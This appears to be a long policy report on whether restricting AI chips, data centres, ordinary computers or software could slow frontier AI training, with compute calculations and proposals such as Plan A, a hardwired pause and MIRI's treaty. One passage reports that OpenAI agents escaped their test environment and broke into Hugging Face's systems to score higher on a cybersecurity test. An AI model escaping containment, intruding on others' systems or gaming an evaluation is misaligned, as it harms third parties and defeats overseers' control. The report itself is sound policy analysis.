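# Whether restricting general-purpose computing could limit the development of frontier AI

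## What it takes to train a frontier model, and which computers can do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models by running very long calculations on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some people who consider this work dangerous want governments to slow or stop it by restricting the computers or software that the calculations need. They disagree about how far the restrictions would have to reach. Some would cover only the chips that AI companies buy for their data centres, while others would also cover laptops and phones, or software as common as a spreadsheet. Opponents reject any restrictions on computation. The dispute depends largely on how much computing it takes to train a frontier model and which machines could supply it.

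### Training and inference

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. A training run is the long computation that sets the parameters from data. The computer takes a passage of text, calculates the model's prediction of the next word or word fragment (a token), compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It does this for trillions of tokens. Inference means running the model after training. The computer calculates a reply to a user's prompt one token at a time, without changing the parameters.

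Both kinds of work consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. "Compute" can mean either the total number of operations or the rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

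By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and inference takes about 2. The rule assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, which many recent designs do not. Under this rule, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP. A 500-token reply from the same model takes about 10^15 FLOP, one hundred-billionth as much. But a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, so its total inference compute can eventually exceed its training compute many times over.

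Developers spend so much on training because more compute has reliably produced better models. A model's average prediction error falls smoothly as compute increases, but particular skills improve much less smoothly. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely add or multiply, and the ability appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The newest model also doesn't always come from the largest training run. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for the earlier GPT-4.5. It focused instead on post-training, the further training that follows the main run, on a smaller model.

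### What separates an AI chip from an ordinary processor

The main processor of a laptop has a few fast cores that handle varied tasks one after another. An AI chip has thousands of simpler units that perform the same multiplication on different numbers at once, which suits the large tables of numbers (matrices) in an AI model. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Chips store numbers more precisely when they use more bits. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so the H100 reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or 4 over the past decade and have little room to go lower.

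Epoch AI tracks chips' memory bandwidth because it, rather than arithmetic speed, often limits inference. To produce one token for one user, a chip has to read all the parameters it is using from memory, and it does little arithmetic on each. The H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes per second, so it can read its entire 80 gigabytes of memory in about 24 milliseconds. A typical laptop, at around 0.1 terabytes per second, would take about 0.8 seconds to read the same amount, if it had that much memory.

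Training also needs fast links between chips. No single chip can hold a trillion-parameter model, so developers spread the model over a group of chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. Other groups work on different parts of the data, and the groups must combine their adjustments to the model at every step. According to figures on the electronics site ALLPCB, Nvidia's NVLink connection carries about seven times as much data between H100 chips as PCI Express, the standard connection inside ordinary computers. Nvidia's more recent systems use NVLink to connect 72 chips in a single rack, and slower networks connect the racks.

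In this report, an AI chip is a processor designed for large matrix calculations and sold mainly to data centres, and an ordinary computer is a laptop, phone, games console or office server sold for general use. The distinction is partly commercial, because AI chips descend from the graphics processors in gaming computers, and a good gaming card still does the same kind of arithmetic, with less memory and slower links. Leading AI chips differ more clearly from ordinary computers. An H100 cost about $34,000 on release, and a leading AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven running continuously. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. There are billions of ordinary computers in the world.

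### One training run, worked through

An H100 that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s would take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 7,900 years, to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s working together would take about 29 days. A laptop that sustains 10^12 FLOP/s would take 10^14 seconds, or about 3 million years.

The sustained rates are assumptions. For the H100, 4 × 10^14 is about 40% of the rated 16-bit speed, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could raise this rate. The laptop figure is rougher. A machine with a strong graphics processor might sustain ten times as much, but would still need about 300,000 years. The calculation also ignores memory limits, which would prevent any laptop from holding the model. The assumed cluster of 100,000 chips is realistic. *Trends in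 AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems, found that the leading ones already had more than 100,000 AI chips and used as much power as a medium-sized city.

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI lists its training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and separately estimates that it used 246 million H100-hours (28,000 chip-years) and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. Together, the two estimates imply that each chip sustained about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, somewhat more than the 10^26 FLOP example assumes. This is only a loose check, because Epoch AI relied largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. At the same rental price of about $2 per H100-hour, the example would cost around $140 million, excluding salaries, failed attempts and preliminary experiments.

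Stronger models have followed Grok 4, and the largest training runs of late 2026 are very probably bigger than its run. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020. Sixteen months of growth at that pace, starting from Grok 4, would lead to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 was already an unusually large run, so the true figure may well be lower, perhaps nearer 10^27. The hardware for a run of this size exists. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s.

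| Training run | H100-years | On 100,000 H100s | On 1.5 million H100s | On one laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 3 days | 5 hours | 320,000 years |
| 10^26 FLOP (the example) | 7,900 | 29 days | 2 days | 3.2 million years |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 40,000 | 145 days | 10 days | 16 million years |
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP (late 2026, extrapolated) | 320,000 | 3.2 years | 77 days | 130 million years |

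All rows use the example's assumed rates, which is why Grok 4 is listed at 40,000 chip-years here but 28,000 in Epoch AI's estimate. The rows are also based on the assumption that every added chip contributes fully, which is harder to achieve in larger clusters.

A developer cannot make up for missing chips just by training for longer. Chips and training methods keep improving, so if a run is long enough, a project that starts later with newer equipment will finish first. Epoch AI estimates that this happens when runs last more than about nine months. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP within nine months takes about 10,500 H100s, and a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP takes about 420,000. The smaller run would take about 4 million laptops, even if they shared the work with no losses.

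### The range of possible restrictions

The mildest rules impose duties on developers of large training runs without restricting hardware. They use a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", whose developers must meet additional requirements. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26 FLOP for reporting to the federal government, until President Trump revoked it on returning to office. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, also uses 10^26 FLOP and requires large developers above that threshold to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. None of these measures forbids a training run of any size, but a stricter law could ban runs above a similar threshold.

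Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate its compute before training begins, an inspector can check the figure afterwards, and small companies and universities stay far below the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold only to decide which models need closer scrutiny, because compute is a poor measure of how harmful a model may be. Compute is also counted inconsistently. Most estimates cover only the final main training run, while the EU counts all the compute that goes into improving a model before release, including post-training and the production of synthetic training data.

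A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates the first known model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok 3, to February 2025. Its central projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though the 2030 figure ranges from 61 to 528 depending on investment and how many companies compete. Meanwhile, improvements in method, known as algorithmic progress, keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so developers can reach it while staying increasingly far below the threshold.

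Controls on AI chips and data centres go further, because they govern who may own or use the machines. Governments could require licences for large purchases, register chips, or inspect the buildings that house them. They could also impose a compute cap, which limits the operations an actor may use or the hardware it may own. A related idea is the inference-only chip, which runs finished models well but is impractical for training new ones. Such a chip might have fast memory but slow links to other chips. The United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Supporters of these controls think they are workable mainly because few companies can make the chips.

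Limits on ordinary computers would affect nearly everyone. A government might restrict the speed or memory of the machines on sale, or the number that one owner may connect. Such proposals are meant to address the concern that people who cannot get AI chips might turn to decentralised training, in which machines in many places train one model over ordinary internet links. The figure of 4 million laptops above is a very crude measure of that risk because it leaves out the practical difficulties.

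Software restrictions are the broadest. A narrow rule could forbid publishing programs written specifically for training large models. But training is ordinary arithmetic, so any sufficiently flexible program can do it, even a spreadsheet, though very slowly. Closing that gap completely would require regulating general-purpose software or allowing computers to run only programs that a reviewer had already approved.

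### Stopping, slowing and preventing spread

People who argue about these measures often have different aims in mind, and evidence that counts heavily against one aim may hardly affect another.

To stop new frontier runs, one or more governments must keep every capable actor below some level of compute, since a single exception would defeat the purpose. On the figures above, preventing any new run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP means keeping everyone under roughly 400,000 H100s or their equivalent, a level only a few companies could exceed. Preventing runs of 10^26 FLOP means keeping everyone under about 10,000, which is much harder because the world has some 20 million AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half.

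Slowing frontier AI development is less demanding than stopping it, and a restriction could do so despite some smuggling. Training compute at the frontier has doubled about every five months since 2020. A rule that halved the compute available to the leading developer would therefore set it back by about five months on that trend, if nothing else changed. Smuggled chips would shorten the delay, but they would not eliminate it unless they replaced most of the lost compute.

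Keeping an existing capability from spreading is a different problem, because the model has already been trained. Anyone who obtains its parameters needs only enough hardware for inference, and the developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters for anyone to use. The trillion-parameter model in the example is too large for a laptop's memory, but a model with a few billion parameters fits easily. The fact that laptops can run useful models is therefore highly relevant to whether governments could contain such models, but it is little evidence that laptops could train the next frontier model.

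### The political setting in 2026

Until recently, mostly specialists discussed restricting computing for AI safety. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, and that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society adapted.

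In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki went further a few weeks later, saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that voluntary slowdowns should become common until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a joint slowdown, with safety standards coordinated among democratic governments and negotiations with China. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support (The Straits Times, *Why Trump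 will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

These were calls for a slowdown and for coordination among companies and states, not for restrictions on laptops or software. But a slowdown that binds unwilling competitors needs some means of enforcement, and control over computing is an obvious candidate.

President Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). He said there could be guardrails but named none, and a day later he called the companies' warnings "a hoax". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals, and said that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. The administration's main reason, which it had already given,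 was that the United States could not pause because China would not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The two sides are closer on this point than the exchange suggests, since the executive who had proposed pacing conceded that the United States and China might never achieve a limit that each could verify (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026).

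## The case for restricting AI chips and leaving ordinary computers alone

People who want to restrict only AI chips point out that almost nobody outside a few companies owns enough of them to train frontier AI. On this view, governments could control those chips while everyone else went on buying and programming computers as they do now. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) would lead to human extinction if companies built it with current methods. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an article on the book's website, says states could find and monitor every facility that matters "with minimal impact on consumer hardware".

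Supporters of this position disagree about how much AI development to allow. The AI Futures Project would let training continue under a shared limit, a group of academics would stop it for about ten years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop it for decades if necessary. All of them would leave today's laptops and phones alone.

### Why chips are easier to control than data or methods

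Many later proposals rely on an argument from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). An AI developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and governments have good reasons not to control people. Compute is physical, and the paper identifies four properties that make it useful for governance: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain.

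Detectability means that large AI projects are hard to hide. The most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had hardware that cost about $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Outsiders can follow the construction of such sites from space. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, examines this as an independent check on incomplete public information. But an owner might build underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images don't show whether the chips in a building are training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

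Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A cloud company, which rents out computing over the internet, can close a customer's account. Nobody can keep others from using a method once it is published. Sastry and colleagues cite the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

Chips are also easy to quantify, because an inspector can count them and each type has a known speed, memory and link capacity. At the rate assumed in the earlier example, 1,000 H100s could complete about 10^25 FLOP in nine months, so an inspector who found that many would know roughly the largest model the site could train in that time. There is no comparable way to measure how much a team of researchers could achieve.

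The supply chain matters most, because it makes the other three properties more useful. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the main bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML alone makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips use. The paper concludes that governments could monitor production or, in the worst case, halt it, and that nobody today could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

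These properties belong to large collections of specialised hardware, so the first safeguard Sastry and colleagues recommend is to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from any controls. They expect phones to contain more and more inference hardware, but don't expect this hardware to suit the training of the most powerful models. They want rules on development as well as use, because regulators would have great difficulty finding every computer that runs a stolen or published model.

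The argument depends on frontier AI continuing to need a lot of compute. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief, gives this as its first reason for focusing controls on compute, and predicts that reliance on computing power will grow. Sastry and colleagues are more guarded. They accept that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute, and that governments would need other tools for those.

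### Plan A: register the chips and raise the ceiling slowly

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how such deals might fail, describes Plan A's timetable, in which the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

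Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the two governments could control AI chips without having to trust each other. They would first take joint control of new chips by telling the few companies that design and make them to supply only licensed customers. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. Finally, they would move nearly all chips to licensed sites where each country could send auditors and install monitoring equipment. The equipment doesn't exist yet, but Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and contributed some of the plan's text, expects it to take one or two years to develop.

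A second post, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, lists the rules that would apply to each part of the industry:

- Chip factories would register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers would do the same, and would need permission to resell chips.
- Data centres would register, accept inspections and meet high standards of protection against cyberattack.
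- Sites that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove which code they were running.
- The chips would eventually carry cryptographic software with which either the United States or China could halt them at any time. Cruder off-switches would serve until that software was ready.

Existing companies would then keep training and selling models below a ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise at the same rate in the early 2030s. Developers would have to publish their methods but could no longer train open-weight models. In the mid-2030s the ceiling would stop rising while researchers, with the help of the AI systems, worked on making more powerful ones safe.

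Alexander compares these rules to US controls on medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, keep records and admit inspectors, while most other people hardly notice. He also points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device cannot contain one, though Plan A includes a fallback for consumer devices in case far more of them come into use. Alexander notes that the Trump administration introduced some rules of this kind in January 2026, including identity checks on chip customers and independent tests of chip performance.

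The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, which Alexander calls "only slightly harder" than controlling new production. But *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, finds that new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold. The missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, based on the world's stock at the end of 2025. If each matched an H100, a tenth of them could complete almost 3 × 10^26 FLOP in nine months, more than half the compute used to train Grok 4. So a cheating government might well train a model of mid-2025 scale. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the hidden chips.

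*Agreements Have a Clock* points out that if factories keep making chips while everyone respects the pause, the total stock grows. A country that later cheated could then reach the paused frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. Plan A has a limited duration partly because of dangers like this. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that its authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

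### The hardwired pause: stop making chips that can train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" in a working paper. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised it in Mint. Under their plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. As supply of the new chips grew, governments would phase out the old ones. People could keep using existing AI models, probably at falling cost, but companies would have no practical way to train better ones.

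Fithian and Holliday gave more detail in an interview with the science magazine Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Holliday said the new chips would restrict certain operations that training requires, but didn't list them. It's fairly clear from how training works which operations these might be.

In each training step, the chips first run the model forwards on a batch of text, essentially as they do in inference. They then work backwards through the model to calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. This backward calculation takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, so training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. Next, the chips combine their gradients, which requires fast links between them. Finally, they overwrite the parameters with slightly adjusted values.

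Inference involves only the forward calculation and needs much less memory than training the same model. A common training set-up holds about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter itself, its gradient and several running averages, and must also store intermediate results. Inference often needs one byte per parameter or less. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is about 16 terabytes for training and one terabyte or less for inference.

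A designer could therefore obstruct training in several ways. The most thorough is to build the parameters of one approved model permanently into the circuit, so that the chip cannot overwrite them. *Mint*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, gives this example and says that such chips already exist. One maker is the start-up Taalas. *Inference Blindness*, by mtrajan, describes the company as merging a model's parameters with the computing circuits. Few customers want a chip that is tied to one model while better models appear every few months. *Mint* argues that a pause would remove this drawback, because an approved model would stay current for years.

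Another option is a programmable chip with less arithmetic capacity or slower links. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that the arithmetic units of a standard AI chip are over 90% idle while it generates text, which suggests that an inference chip could do without many of them. But these restrictions would also make some inference worse. *The Inference Shift*, an article in the technology newsletter Stratechery, points out that reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic and that large models need fast links for inference too. A government would have to find limits that made large training runs impractical but kept ordinary use of large models affordable. Chips with fixed parameters avoid this tradeoff, but they have to be replaced whenever the model changes.

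Making enough inference-only chips would take years, and companies could still train models on existing chips in the meantime. Governments would need to register these existing chips and check how their owners used them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlines equipment that would record each forward calculation, along with the machine and time, to help inspectors distinguish inference from training. Governments could also require companies to use all their compute for inference. The AI Futures Project suggests this for the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*, until rules that allow some training are ready.

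The authors think the pause could last about ten years, mainly because cheating would have to happen on such a large scale. According to Fithian, OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. That would be about 5 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s at the earlier rate, and probably 10^27 or more on the faster chips now in use. The Mint article estimates that a project well beyond the current frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. During that time, its owner would have to persuade inspectors that the chips were doing something else, such as profitable inference. Fithian adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

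The supply chain would limit any attempt to replace the missing chips. Shipping one of ASML's most advanced machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. China has tried hard to develop its own supply chain, but Fithian says it still needs parts from abroad. Governments could use the same bottlenecks to shrink the stock of training-capable chips during the pause. This is an advantage over a pause that leaves production running, given the problem that *Agreements Have a Clock* describes.

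Finding the old chips is a weaker part of the plan. Fithian points out that businesses record expensive equipment to reduce their taxes, so most chips have left a long paper trail. These records should work well for finding chips at companies that have nothing to hide, but they are much less reassuring about a government that wants to conceal its own. The Mint article accepts that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census. It also makes the length of the pause depend on how fast training methods improve, since more efficient methods would make cheating easier to hide. Its ten-year figure assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can check on the other. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for some time, and that political willingness may be the hardest part.

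### The MIRI agreement: a low limit on all training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, wants much stricter limits. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. No one could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent capacity in other chips, outside a monitored site.

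The upper limit is about one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Several smaller models also exceeded it, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will make models of any given size more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

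Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000. At the rate used earlier, they would take almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an owner who stayed within the hardware limit could hardly break the ban on large runs. But they would pass 10^22 FLOP, the threshold above which runs need approval, in about 18 days. The coalition would therefore have to rely more on law and intelligence work than on the hardware limit to enforce the approval rule for medium-sized runs. A laptop that sustained 10^12 FLOP/s would need more than 300 years to reach even 10^22 FLOP.

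To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to monitored chips, because Scher and colleagues don't think remote checks are reliable enough. The coalition could use sanctions against countries outside the agreement, and could take stronger action to disrupt a project that came close to superintelligence.

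Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, which other supporters of chip controls usually avoid proposing. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued, they write, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". They would rather stop the relevant research, which they think involves only thousands or tens of thousands of people. So their proposal can leave laptops alone only by restricting research, which many scientists would find more objectionable than chip inspections.

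For the same reason, a treaty that covered only large training runs would have to start before anyone had built a model that is dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues warn that once such a model exists, governments have to control inference too, which takes more intrusive measures. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), also by MIRI researchers, lists restrictions on inference among the powers that governments may need. Scher and colleagues believed that their agreement would be technically sufficient in late 2025, but warned that better AI or new methods could change this. They saw no political will for the agreement. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

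### Which of these mechanisms exist

Governments already use some of the proposed measures, but others have not been built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the published literature and sorts 20 mechanisms by how ready they are. Some appear at more than one level of readiness because a simple version is ready and a secure one isn't. The table gives the main examples.

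| Readiness | Monitoring and verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, customs data, on-site inspection | Closing cloud accounts, export controls, reporting duties above a compute threshold |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, identity checks on customers, software that checks a chip's location | Limits on cluster size through outside networks, broad controls on chip production |
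| Needs research | Counters that record a chip's FLOP, cryptographic proof of what a training run did | Off-switches, remote disabling, licences enforced by the chip |
| Speculative | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties | Limits on links that are part of the chip itself |

Ansari finds that the mechanisms most important for verifying a treaty are mostly the least mature. Those that are ready tend to give general information or depend on cooperation. For example, automated classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has tested them systematically against owners who disguise their work. Inspectors can visit a data centre today, but they can't watch thousands of machines continuously.

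Location checks are among the more promising near-term tools. A chip answers coded messages from servers at known places, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, since no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for methods the United States could introduce within about a year. They favour ones that private companies can run alongside the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency, because it has few staff.

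Plan A's registration and inspection rules are therefore mostly feasible, but its halt function is not yet. In one published design, thousands of tiny blocks on a chip would each periodically need a new cryptographic licence, and would stop the chip if none arrived. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's chip area, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years until enough chips have them. If work began in 2029, when Plan A's agreement starts, the mechanisms would be in wide use between mid-2034 and 2037. The pause is due in 2035, so development would have to start before the agreement, or the two countries would need the cruder switches for longer.

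Ansari doesn't rate inference-only chips separately. The closest mechanism Ansari does rate is a chip with built-in limits on its links, which is speculative. Chips with fixed parameters are more developed, since companies already make them for commercial reasons. MIRI's agreement needs the least new technology, because its inspectors would be physically present. It would also require governments to give one another the most access to their facilities.

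An owner with enough skill and physical access could probably defeat some on-chip controls. Since perfect protection is unrealistic, Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes most enforcement mechanisms as policy proposals that engineers cannot yet build. It also argues that a complete shutdown would interrupt harmless work on the same machines, and favors chips that run AI at full speed until someone needs to slow them down.

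### A ban on new data centres

A ban on building AI data centres would need none of this technology. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres in the United States. Officials could enforce such a ban fairly easily, because a large data centre needs land, permits and a lot of electricity. Like the other proposals, it would leave ordinary computers alone, but it would target AI companies much less precisely.

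If a ban covered only new sites, companies could keep training at existing ones. On the earlier assumptions, Colossus 2 alone could complete a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP in about 77 days. A ban would do more to limit future growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the computing performance per watt of leading systems has grown by about 34% a year. If a site upgraded its chips at that pace without getting more power, its capacity would grow about 2.4-fold in three years. The training compute of frontier models would grow 125-fold in that time if it kept increasing fivefold each year. Companies could make up some of the difference by moving chips from inference to training, so the public might lose access to existing AI services before frontier training slowed very much. They could also build abroad, unless other countries adopted similar rules.

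In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues give broad bans on new data centres as an example of the poorly reasoned measures a public backlash might produce. They work with the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, and are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. They want any intervention to target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to delay the spread of existing AI as little as possible. A general ban on construction meets neither condition, because the same data centres are used to train new models and to run existing ones.

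## The case for limiting ordinary computers as well

A few writers doubt that dangerous AI will always need far more computing than ordinary people own. They expect that researchers will find a much more efficient way to train AI and will publish it, as they have published many earlier advances. People with good gaming computers might then build dangerous models at home, and governments that controlled only data centres could not stop them. People who think this is likely have a reason to limit ordinary computers too, preferably before the discovery.

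### How little computing a dangerous model might need

The main evidence is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes estimates that signals cross the connections between the brain's nerve cells (synapses) 10^13 to 10^14 times per second. Byrnes therefore considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound on the computing speed needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, can perform 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Other estimates differ enormously. Byrnes mentions a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that is orders of magnitude higher, and a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, that AGI needs very little compute.

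These estimates are for running an AGI, and training it could take much more computation. Suppose a brain-like program had to learn for 30 years, as long as a human adult might have. At 10^14 FLOP/s, this would take about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example. A hundred RTX 4090s could finish in about five months if they divided the work perfectly. So a small business might be able to train an AGI if it had an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a brain.

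Nobody has such an algorithm. A commenter on Byrnes's post also notes that the RTX 4090 reaches its top speed only on dense matrix multiplication, whereas few of the brain's connections are active at any moment. A card that simulated the brain directly would be much slower than its rating suggests. The brain shows that general intelligence can run on modest hardware, but we can't infer from it when, or whether, researchers will achieve this on chips like today's.

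### Cogliati's limits

The strictest proposal comes from a blog post, Josh Cogliati's *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?* (2025). Under it, anyone could own a computer with up to 512 KiB of memory (about half a million bytes), a speed of 10 million FLOP/s and one or two floppy disk drives. People who accepted a licence could have up to 1 GiB (about a billion bytes) and 1 billion FLOP/s, and nobody could own anything more powerful. Licence holders could not use these machines for AI research, and the licence would restrict which programs they ran.

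To enforce the limits, Cogliati would gradually close advanced chip factories. The finest features on today's chips measure tens of nanometres or less. He thinks factories limited to features of 1 micrometre or larger, as in the 1980s, could make only much weaker computers. A limit of 10 micrometres would make any computer above the danger level expensive.

The table compares the two limits with other machines. The figures for the phone and laptop are rough, and the assessments are from Cogliati's earlier post, *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*

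| Machine | Memory | FLOP/s | Cogliati's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 (1982) | 64 KiB | 25 thousand | Almost certainly safe on its own |
| **Limit without a licence** | 512 KiB | 10 million | |
| Cray-1 supercomputer (1975) | 8 MiB | 160 million | Probably safe from accidental AGI |
| **Limit with a licence** | 1 GiB | 1 billion | |
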